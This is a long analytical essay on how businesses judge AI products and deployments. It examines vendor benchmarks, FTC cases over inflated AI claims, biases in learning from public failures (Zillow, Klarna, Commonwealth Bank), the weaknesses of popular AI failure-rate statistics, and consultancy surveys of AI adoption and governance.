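Outside medicine, buyers often have to rely on tests that vendors can choose to avoid. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of lawyers with three specialist legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both the specialist tools and ChatGPT were at least as accurate as the lawyers. Newer models have come out since the comparison.

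The Vals evaluation is less useful for choosing between products because the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be too high. Suppose six tools each have a true accuracy of 75% and the two with the lowest scores withdraw. On a test of 200 questions, the other four will score about 1.5 percentage points too high on average. This small error matters less to a buyer than the lack of scores for the tools that withdrew, which may be the ones it is considering.

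Alexi (2025) announced on the day of publication that the test had established it as "one of the most dependable enterprise-ready AI platforms", and also noted that many well-known companies had not taken part. A test of 200 research questions can support a claim about accuracy on similar questions, but it can't show that a product is dependable across a whole firm. Since ChatGPT also matched the lawyers, a buyer should ask what a specialist tool adds. An interviewee in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* pointed out that 70% accuracy would still leave many answers for a lawyer to correct.

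### Claims that regulators have challenged

Regulators occasionally compare a vendor's claim with test results. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. It also alleged that Workado had claimed to have developed the tool using a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. As with the sepsis models, a tool that works on one kind of case may fail on another.

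The FTC brought a similar case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. According to the FTC's complaint, tests by a US government laboratory showed that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. In a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

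All three companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlements require the companies to have evidence for similar claims in future, and DoNotPay also agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, so three cases can't show how common false claims are. It also brought these cases after customers had bought the products.

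A company can protect itself earlier by putting the vendor's claim in the contract. The retailer's contract could define a resolved enquiry and reduce the vendor's fee if the agent resolves fewer than 50% of enquiries. The retailer could then recover some money without proving that the vendor had deceived it. A vendor might have good reasons to refuse these terms, such as doubts about the quality of the retailer's records, but the retailer should then stop using 50% in its business case.

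## Public failures and what they teach decision makers

Independent tests like those of Epic's models don't exist for most AI products, so many managers judge the risk of a deployment partly by what happened to other companies. The cases they hear about can make the risk seem larger than it is, because dramatic failures are easy to remember, or smaller, because most ordinary failures never become public. The best-known published failure rates don't solve this problem, because they don't measure what people think they measure.

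### Memorable failures and missing ones

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people use an "availability heuristic", judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with K. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

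The heuristic often works because common events tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that drivers who pass an overturned car will think for a while that accidents are more likely. They didn't test this illustration, and their experiments used word lists and puzzles rather than business decisions. Still, an investment committee that has just read about a chatbot insulting customers could easily overestimate the risk of a similar failure and reject a useful agent.

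A lack of memorable examples can lead decision makers to underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains, which found that managers seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods. A committee that has never heard of an AI agent leaking customers' addresses may likewise not consider that possibility.

Managers would be misled even with perfect memories, because the cases they can learn from are a biased sample. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, calls this the undersampling of failure. Failed companies disappear, and business books and magazines mostly cover successful ones. Suppose 100 companies deploy AI agents and 40 of the deployments fail. If 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public, a manager can find 54 successes and 4 failures. The failure rate among the public cases is 4 in 58, or about 7%, while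 the true rate is 40%.

A manager who reads only the news could have the opposite problem, since reporters may prefer to cover failures. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which half of the failures make the news, but only 5% of the successes do.

| Where the manager looks | Visible successes (of 60) | Visible failures (of 40) | Visible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' case studies and conference talks | 54 | 4 | 7% |
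| News stories | 3 | 20 | 87% |

Decision makers can correct for this bias only if they know how much of each outcome goes unreported. If the manager in the first row knew that one failure in ten becomes public, 4 visible failures would imply 40 in total. If the proportion were one in five, they would imply 20, and if it were one in twenty, 80. With 60 successes in each case, the failure rate could be anywhere from 25% to 57%, so the 4 public failures alone are little help in estimating it.

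Undersampling failures can also make risky practices look good. Suppose 100 companies replace their call centres with AI all at once, and half gain $10 million while the other half lose $10 million. Another 100 companies do it gradually and all break even. The average result is zero for both groups. But if the companies that lost $10 million go out of business, a manager who studies the survivors will see an average gain of $10 million from replacing everything at once and no gain from doing it gradually.

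Knowing about failures isn't enough if people judge decisions by their outcomes. In a 2004 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Denrell points out that people tend to credit a decision that worked to visionary management and call a similar one reckless if it failed. He also concedes that understanding these biases doesn't reveal what causes success, since luck and many other factors are involved.

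### How failures become public

Some failures become public because a customer sues. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The case became one of the best-known customer-service chatbot failures, but hardly anyone would have heard of it if the airline had paid him when he first complained. Most customers wouldn't go to a tribunal over such a small sum.

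Reporters learn of a failure only if someone tells them about it or outsiders can see the result. A customer can post a screenshot of a rude chatbot, but outsiders can't see a forecasting tool ordering too much stock. Even when such a problem reaches the press, its cause may be unclear. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed*, passes on a report that Walmart's automatic restocking system had left employees with storerooms full of surplus goods, but notes that it was uncertain whether the system used AI.

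Incident databases gather such cases. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Both therefore miss most incidents that the press doesn't report. They also don't count deployments, so they can't provide a failure rate. Fifty incidents with customer-service agents would be a 5% rate among 1,000 deployments but 0.05% among 100,000.

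The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. In *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them*, Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) argue that sharing information about AI failures can help others anticipate, prevent or limit them. They wrote the paper for MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. They don't test the idea, but sharing information would address the flood managers' problem, because a risk team that reads about fifty incidents will probably find some it had not imagined.

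Company filings seem a more promising source, since the law requires listed companies to describe their main risks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The paper counted a discussion of risk as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

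| Year of publication | Reports mentioning the company's own use of AI | Reports mentioning a risk from AI | Reports with substantive discussion of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 25.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 36.8% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 45.2% | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The annual reports hardly mention actual harm from AI. The model flagged passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing a past incident that AI had caused, but when the researchers read them, they found that only four described one. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that annual reports are the wrong place to look for incidents, and that the count is a poor measure of how often they happen. A manager would be making a serious mistake to take the lack of reported harm as good news.

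The growth in mentions of risk is also less informative than it looks. The most common category in 2025 was strategic or competitive risk, which appeared in 27.4% of reports, while operational or technical problems appeared in 24.2%. A company worried that its rivals will use AI better has a reason to deploy it faster. Some companies may be vague because specific admissions could upset investors or help someone sue, while others may have nothing specific to report.

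The adoption figures are less reliable than the risk figures. In a sample that a person checked, 57% of the passages the model labelled as adoption described it, compared with 82% for risk. But hundreds of reports mention risk each year, while four in the entire collection describe an incident, and errors of that size couldn't obscure such a large difference.

New laws will make some incidents harder to hide, but probably not the ones that matter most to the retailer. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to companies that deploy them. They also concern severe dangers, so the retailer wouldn't have to report an agent that invented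 a refund policy.

### Forecasts and results at three companies

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. In early 2019 it told investors that within three to five years it could be buying 5,000 homes a month and earning $20 billion a year from them. The business depended on predicting what a home would sell for several months later, which Zillow did using both algorithms and human judgement. In 2021 it began using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as its opening cash offer for some homes.

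One warning was on Zillow's own website. The Zestimate's median error was about 2% for homes on the market but about 7% for homes that weren't, because a seller's asking price reveals a lot about what a home is worth. Zillow made most of its offers to people who had not yet listed their homes.

Owners could also choose whether to accept Zillow's offers, which would make even unbiased errors expensive. If offers are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners accept only those above their home's true value, the buyer will overpay by an average of 4%. This is a form of the winner's curse. The example isn't an estimate of Zillow's losses, because Zillow inspected homes and charged fees.

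In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for a single quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He was describing overprecision, although the original growth target was also too optimistic. An unusual housing market during the pandemic and a shortage of renovation workers also contributed. Zillow went back to earning money from other people's sales, and in 2022 it agreed to let sellers on its site request offers from Opendoor, a former rival.

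Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a forecast much closer to the retailer's. In February 2024 it announced that an AI agent built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the agent's first month. Klarna said the agent was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and would improve profits by an estimated $40 million that year. The company had only a month of results, which was an obvious reason for caution. Customers with complicated problems may take longer than that to find out whether an answer was right.

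In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It kept its AI agent, though many commentators treated the rehiring as proof that the agent had failed. In November 2025 Klarna reported that the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. These are Klarna's own estimates, and it had a reason to present them favourably because it had sold shares to the public two months earlier. If they are roughly right, the forecast of savings was sound but the forecast of quality was too optimistic. Managers would misjudge the savings if they remembered only the rehiring, or the quality of service if they saw only the 2024 announcement.

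Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller mistake that came to light sooner. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its account, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

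In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting that the jobs were not redundant and that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant factors. It let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave, and said it would review its internal processes. The bot may have worked as intended, since a bot can handle thousands of calls while the total number of calls rises for other reasons. The bank's mistake was to base its forecast of staffing needs on what the bot was doing, without properly allowing for the rest of the workload.

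The case made international news although it involved only 45 jobs at a bank with tens of thousands of employees. It became public because the employees had a union. At a company without one, the same error might have led only to longer queues and perhaps some quiet hiring a few months later.

### Popular failure rates

A failure rate could correct for all of this if it came from a representative sample of deployments with a clear definition of failure, but the three most popular figures do not.

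The most famous statistic on corporate AI failures, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Fortune (2025) spread the figure, reporting that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth while the vast majority have little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Technology shares fell within days. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), traders were also reacting to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and mistook the report for a verdict on AI as a whole.

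Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, traced the 95% figure to its source. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. Most of the 95% had never run a pilot. Among the organisations that had, 25% succeeded. The report's own description of its results also counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

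The choice between these two rates could decide whether the retailer buys its agent. Suppose success would save $1.3 million a year and failure would lose $200,000. With a 5% chance of success, the retailer should expect to lose $125,000 a year, so it shouldn't buy the agent. With a 25% chance, it should expect to gain $175,000 a year.

But the retailer shouldn't rely on the 25% either. To count as a success, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. A project that broke even, or began to pay off after nine months, would count as a failure. The retailer's agent might well fail by that standard while saving $300,000 a year. Some companies may also have still been running their pilots.

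The sample is too small to support either figure. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin, the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. He thinks the 5% probably comes from the interviews, in which case it represents two or three companies. About ten companies would have run pilots, and two or three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from under 10% to over 50%. Wiblin calls the 25% impressive for the AI models of 2024, but a figure this uncertain is weak support for that judgment.

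The same report contains more favourable results that got less attention. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out that 80% of the companies had investigated general-purpose AI tools and 40% had implemented them successfully, which seems a decent record. Staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used such tools for work. NANDA's researchers discounted this because the tools mainly improved individual productivity, not profits.

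They also stood to gain from the diagnosis. Wiblin notes that all four were developing or selling AI agent technology, which the report recommends as the remedy for failing pilots, and that the report names NANDA as one of the best ways forward. They may sincerely believe this, but a vendor can exaggerate the failure of existing products as easily as the success of its own, and buyers who distrust promises may find a high failure rate more convincing.

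The second figure, that 80% of AI projects fail, is usually attributed to RAND, a US research organisation, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear that RAND was citing other research. RAND's own researchers interviewed 65 AI experts and identified five main causes of failure. These interviews can help explain why projects fail, but they can't establish the failure rate.

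The 80% figure may come from surveys like those Kahn mentioned in 2022, in which business leaders estimated that between 83% and 92% of AI projects fail. These were opinions, probably based on differing ideas of failure, and they predate ChatGPT. The surveys appeared in a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company sells AI software and promises that customers won't pay unless they see a benefit within 30days. High failure rates elsewhere make that promise more attractive.

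People have since made the figure more precise but no more accurate. MyBusinessFuture's *80% AI Failure Rate* (2026) claims that RAND "documented" in late 2025 that 80.3% of companies' AI projects fail to deliver their promised value. The decimal suggests a count of projects and outcomes, which RAND's interviews could not have produced. A manager should ask to see the study before using the number.

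The same article reports a Gartner survey from April 2026, in which one in five AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations failed completely and 57% of managers had experienced at least one failure. The two figures are consistent, because if each project has a 20% chance of failing, a manager who has run four has a 59% chance of having seen at least one fail. Quoting the 57% as the failure rate would almost triple it. The 20% figure is also far below 80%, partly because a project can fall short of its promised value without failing completely.

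The third popular figure also comes from Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The figure can't come from a sample of outcomes, because it concerns future cancellations. Gartner's announcement cited a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, but the poll measured how much their organisations had invested in agents. Nobody can check the prediction until the end of 2027, and doing so will require a list of projects kept up to then.

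A cancelled project isn't necessarily a failure, because a cheap pilot can be worth running even if it will probably be cancelled, as in Tewari's model. A company that never cancels projects could have a much worse record than one that does.

HFS Research's finding on how many AI programmes met their business case is more useful to a buyer than any of the three popular figures, though it relies on companies' own reports. The retailer's past software projects may be even more useful.

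### Learning from other organisations' failures

A company that hears of another's failure doesn't necessarily act on it. Researchers have studied this in industries where failures are hard to hide. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, studied US commercial banks, and their results were broadly consistent with banks learning from other banks' troubles in ways that helped them survive. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch rockets learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly.

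Neither study concerns AI, where the conditions are very different. When a rocket explodes, the failure is obvious, and engineers usually investigate the cause. When a bank fails, regulators have its accounts. A company that abandons an AI agent may never find out whether the problem was the model, the company's data or the staff's reluctance to use the agent, and it has little reason to tell its competitors about the failure.

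How decision makers learn about a failure may also matter. In *Coactive Vicarious Learning*, Myers (2018) argues that earlier theories treated learning from others as one-way observation and imitation, and neglected the relationship between the people involved. The paper is theoretical, but it suggests that the retailer's head of customer service might learn more from an hour with someone who ran a disappointing agent than from a published case study. That person could explain what they had expected and when they first had doubts, which companies rarely publish.

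Other people's failures may also be easier to accept than one's own. Burkus, in *Why we learn best when others fail*, recommends that organisations study them for this reason. He adds that teams should review their successes too, because people usually move on to the next project when something has gone well without asking why.

That advice is especially useful for near misses, which look like successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge a spacecraft mission manager who made the same decisions in every version of the story. People rated the manager about as highly when the mission had escaped disaster by luck as when it had gone smoothly, and much lower when it had failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk, apparently because they treated each lucky escape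 as evidence of safety.

These experiments didn't involve AI either, but an AI agent can produce many near misses. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly promises a refund in 1% of its million enquiries a year. Most of the 10,000 customers forget or get the refund anyway, and 20 complain. A manager who counts complaints will conclude that the agent almost never makes this mistake. Reading 500 randomly chosen conversations would reveal about five such promises, probably long before a customer takes the retailer to court.

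## Surveys of AI adoption and governance

A company will learn from its AI agent's near misses only if someone there has the job of finding them. Giving someone that job is part of AI governance, the rules and checks a company uses to control its AI systems. Nearly all large US public companies report having an AI policy, but many admit that they have bypassed it or can't detect unapproved AI agents. Consultants call this a governance gap, and their estimates of its size depend on which companies they survey and which controls they ask about. Also, executives who admit to a gap aren't being overconfident about it.

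### How many companies use AI

A company that doesn't use AI has little need to govern it, so any estimate of the gap depends on which companies count as users. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of companies in the four countries they studied used it. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), put the figure at 88% of organisations in 2025 and 89% in 2026.

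*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three US surveys from late 2025. The table adds two more results from the Census Bureau's survey, one from its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The last two rows come from the US part of Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

| Who counts as a user | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | Allen |
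| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees that used AI | 37% | Census Bureau |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
| US companies that use any of seven kinds of AI | 69% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 78% | Allen |

Company size explains part of the range. The Census Bureau's main figure gives every company equal weight, and about 95% of US companies have fewer than 50 employees, although companies with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. In McKinsey's survey, about a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

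Allen thinks the estimates probably vary mainly because the surveys use different samples and count different things. But weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employees raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures in the table. Even among companies with at least 250 employees, the bureau found that only 37% used AI. Much of the remaining difference must come from how the surveys word the question and who answers it.

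The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks. Its question was narrower until late 2025, so respondents may still think only of substantial uses, and about one in ten don't know the answer. Allen adds that senior leaders, who answer Yotzov and colleagues' survey, may now feel pressure to report using AI. McKinsey surveys people at all levels and counts any organisation that regularly uses AI in at least one business function, so a company would count if its marketing team regularly wrote newsletters with a chatbot. Only 44% of the organisations that used AI were scaling it across the enterprise.

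Changes in survey wording can also look like growth in adoption. The Census Bureau's figure has risen about 21 percentage points from 3.7% in September 2023, but roughly 8 of those points came from broadening the question, according to figures in Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times since 2017.

The definition of AI use can make the same governance look good or bad. Suppose 15 of 100 companies have an AI policy. If 25 of the 100 count as using AI, at most 60% of those companies have a policy. If the definition includes casual use and 69 companies qualify, at most 22% do. The second figure looks alarming, but a company where two people draft emails with a chatbot needs much less governance than a retailer whose agent can issue refunds.

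### From a policy to a working control

Governance maturity is the extent to which a company's controls exist and work in practice. Executives can give only an overall impression of it, but an outsider can check specific controls. The retailer could show its AI policy, an inventory of its AI systems with a named owner for each, and an approval for the agent dated before its launch. It could also show results from testing the agent on the retailer's own enquiries, records of someone monitoring the agent's conversations, and an incident plan showing when staff last rehearsed switching the agent off.

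The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026), published in September, covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its systems. At least 24% therefore reported having a policy but being unable to detect agents that broke it. About half of the companies piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them.

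Some of the other 74% may also be unable to detect unauthorised agents. Some executives may have assumed their security team would notice one. A company could test this by starting ten harmless unapproved agents and counting how many the team finds. If optimism about controls affects these answers, it is more likely to affect those of the executives who reported no problem than those of the 26% who did.

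In the same survey, 47% said their company had bypassed its governance process to meet a deployment deadline. This figure could reflect either widespread disregard for the rules or fairly rare lapses. A company that skips the process in one launch out of fifty has a 45% chance of having done so at least once in thirty launches, and it would then give the same answer as a company that bypasses every review. To tell them apart, EY would need to know what share of launches skipped the process.

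Neely also reports that 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. That is hard to reconcile with the previous section, where researchers found only four AI incidents in 9,821 UK annual reports. The countries and companies differ, but executives may also tell a pollster things their company would not tell investors, or use "material" more loosely than a securities lawyer would.

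In a March 2026 poll of 500 leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, EY (2026) found that 52% of departmental AI projects were operating without formal approval or oversight. This can only be a rough estimate, because a company without a complete inventory can't count the projects missing from it. Half of the leaders said whoever ran AI governance could independently halt an important project that failed its safety checks, while 42% said this required the board or chief executive.

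*The AI proof gap* (2026), by Grant Thornton, another consulting firm, surveyed 950 US business leaders and found that only 20% had a tested plan for responding to AI failures. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 6% of the 1,754 business and government leaders EY surveyed could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. The industry website AI, Data & Analytics Network cites a European survey by ISACA, an association of IT professionals, in which 31% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy.

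| Part of governance | Finding | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 98% had a formal one | EY, September 2026 |
| Policy | 31% had a formal, comprehensive one | ISACA |
| Inventory | 26% could not detect unauthorised agents | EY, September 2026 |
| Approval | 52% of departmental projects lacked formal approval or oversight | EY, March 2026 |
| Testing | 92% of those using assurance reviews found problems | EY, September 2026 |
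| Monitoring and recovery | 6% covered most or all agents | EY, December 2026 |
| Incident plan | 20% had tested one | Grant Thornton |

The difference between 98% and 6% exaggerates the gap between policy and practice, because the surveys covered different companies and a company needed several capabilities at once to be counted in the 6%. Small differences in wording also affect the results. Only 5% of Grant Thornton's respondents let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, but 41% of EY's respondents in December let agents make or approve material business decisions. Both figures could describe the same companies if a person reviews most of the decisions.

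Incident rates vary for similar reasons. In its December survey, EY found that 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past year. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives and found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation. It counted any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct.

Even 54 incidents a year may be too low. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports that these organisations expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than they had at the time. They therefore had about 1,200 agents each, and each agent had one recorded incident every 22 years on average. IBM also estimates that each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. Either the agents were extraordinarily reliable or the organisations missed most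 of the agents' mistakes, as the retailer would if it counted only complaints.

### Different answers within the same company

Grant Thornton found that the executives closest to AI systems were more confident than operations leaders about workforce readiness. Among heads of IT and technology, 39% said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers, who run the departments that have to use it. The technology leaders were also less worried about regulatory uncertainty over AI agents (20% against 54%).

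The technology leaders may have been thinking about whether staff had the software and training, while the operating officers saw how people did their work. But nobody measured how ready the workforces were, so the more optimistic group wasn't necessarily wrong. If the two groups came from different companies, some of the gap may also reflect differences between those companies.

Both groups were executives, so this comparison doesn't show what engineers think. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives and ordinary employees the same questions, but about jobs and productivity. A useful governance survey would ask a chief executive and the engineer who maintains the company's AI agent whether an inventory of AI systems exists, then ask each to produce it.

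EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives and found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than their colleagues were. While 72% of executives said they had integrated and scaled AI in most or all of their initiatives, only a third of the companies had protocols covering every part of EY's framework for responsible AI.

In a follow-up survey, EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives to identify suitable controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. These results are more informative than most of the figures above because they don't depend on people's opinions of their own company. But EY chose both the questions and the correct answers, and the low scores could reflect how hard the questions were. To show overconfidence, EY would also need to ask the executives how many answers they expected to get right.

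### Pressure and overconfidence

Many executives say their governance is inadequate. In IBM's survey, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy. In EY's March poll, 78% said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. These executives may be right, in which case they have judged their own poor controls accurately.

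Grant Thornton found that 78% of leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. This group presumably includes people who were fairly confident. The audit was hypothetical, so nobody knows how many companies would have passed. The other 22% would be the best place to look for overconfidence, because an auditor could check whether their confidence was justified.

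*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents in EY's September survey knew their organisation had bypassed its own process to deploy AI faster. Bypassing a known control suggests that people were under pressure rather than simply confident that the process was working. In IBM's survey, 80% of technology executives said the chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. In EY's March poll, 85% said their company put speed to market ahead of exhaustive pre-launch checks.

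In a survey for OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of decision-makers said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year, and 33% had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools took too long to arrive (EconoTimes, *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 2026). A separate survey found that 91% of executives had AI governance policies (KESQ, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*, 2026).

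Optimism can still affect how people respond to the pressure. Suppose an eight-week review of the retailer's agent has a 10% chance of preventing a $1 million loss, so the review is worth $100,000. The sponsor expects the agent to resolve 50% of enquiries and save $1.3 million a year. At that rate, an eight-week delay would cost $200,000, and skipping the review seems sensible. If the agent actually resolves 30%, the delay costs only about $46,000 and the company should do the review. The sponsor could therefore skip a worthwhile review because the savings forecast was too high, even if the risk estimate was correct.

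### Why the figures do not make a trend

Most sponsors of these surveys, like the consulting firms that survey returns on AI, have something to sell. EY and Grant Thornton sell advice on governance, and IBM and OneTrust sell software for it, so they have a reason to choose questions that are likely to reveal problems. For example, Grant Thornton's report includes five questions about a company's AI controls and strategy, and places a company in the "AI proof gap" if it answers no to any of them. If a company had an independent 80% chance of answering yes to each question, it would have a 67% chance of falling into the gap.

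The answers are also self-reported, and the respondents differ from survey to survey. The organisations in IBM's study had an average of 33,500 employees. A manager at a company with 200 employees can't assume that these problems are as common there, or that a simpler business needs the same controls.

A change in a survey's sample can produce a trend when no company has changed. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. At companies with revenue up to $5 billion, 90% of respondents said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. The overall figure of 87% implies that about 85% of respondents worked at the smaller companies. If next year's sample were split equally between smaller and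 larger companies, the overall figure would fall to 80% without any company improving its governance.

It would be a mistake to compare the third of companies that had full protocols in EY's 2025 survey with the 6% that had full control of their agents in December 2026. EY asked about different things, so governance could have improved even though the second figure is lower. To measure a trend, a researcher would need to ask the same companies the same questions each year, and preferably ask for the documents too.

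### Governance and business results

Grant Thornton reports that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI had seen revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still piloting it. The firm presents this as evidence that governance improves performance. But the two groups are at different stages of AI use, and a company that uses AI throughout its business has far more opportunity to earn money from it than one running a pilot, regardless of governance.

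Among organisations with fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing the hypothetical audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting. Combined with the previous result, this difference would make governance look valuable even if it had no effect. The table uses 100 hypothetical organisations at each stage and assumes that, within a stage, confident organisations are no more likely than others to have revenue growth.

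| | Very confident of passing an audit | With revenue growth | Less confident | With revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully integrated (100) | 74 | 43 | 26 | 15 |
| Piloting (100) | 7 | 1 | 93 | 14 |
| Total | 81 | 44 (54%) | 119 | 29 (24%) |

In the example, confident organisations appear more than twice as likely to have revenue growth, even though governance has no effect on revenue. Grant Thornton could check for this by comparing confident and less confident organisations at the same stage.

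The report also describes the groups as the same organisations at different points on one journey. But Grant Thornton surveyed each respondent once, in February or March 2026, so it did not follow any organisation from one stage to the next. Some of those still piloting may never progress, perhaps because their pilots failed. In its press release, Grant Thornton (2026) warns readers not to take the reported correlations as evidence of causation.

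Success may also lead to better governance. A company that makes money from AI can afford to hire people to oversee it, and has more to lose if something goes wrong. Well-managed companies may be good at both governing AI and profiting from it. One person usually answers all the survey questions, so an executive who feels positive about the company may rate both its governance and its results highly.

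EY's second 2025 survey has similar problems. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Monitoring may have helped, but companies that monitor their AI are also better able to notice savings, so the others may have saved just as much without knowing it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that EY also found that companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks. The principles may have prevented problems, or these companies may have been more cautious from the start.

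IBM's results are harder to attribute to governance alone. IBM scored governance on seven features, including ownership, access controls, monitoring and the ability to override an agent. Organisations that built such controls into their systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and deployed 16 times as many agents. If both figures compare the same groups and IBM counted total incidents, the first group had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Some of that difference probably reflects what the agents do, since a company with thousands of them may use most for simple tasks. IBM also notes in its full report that the associations it found don't prove causality.

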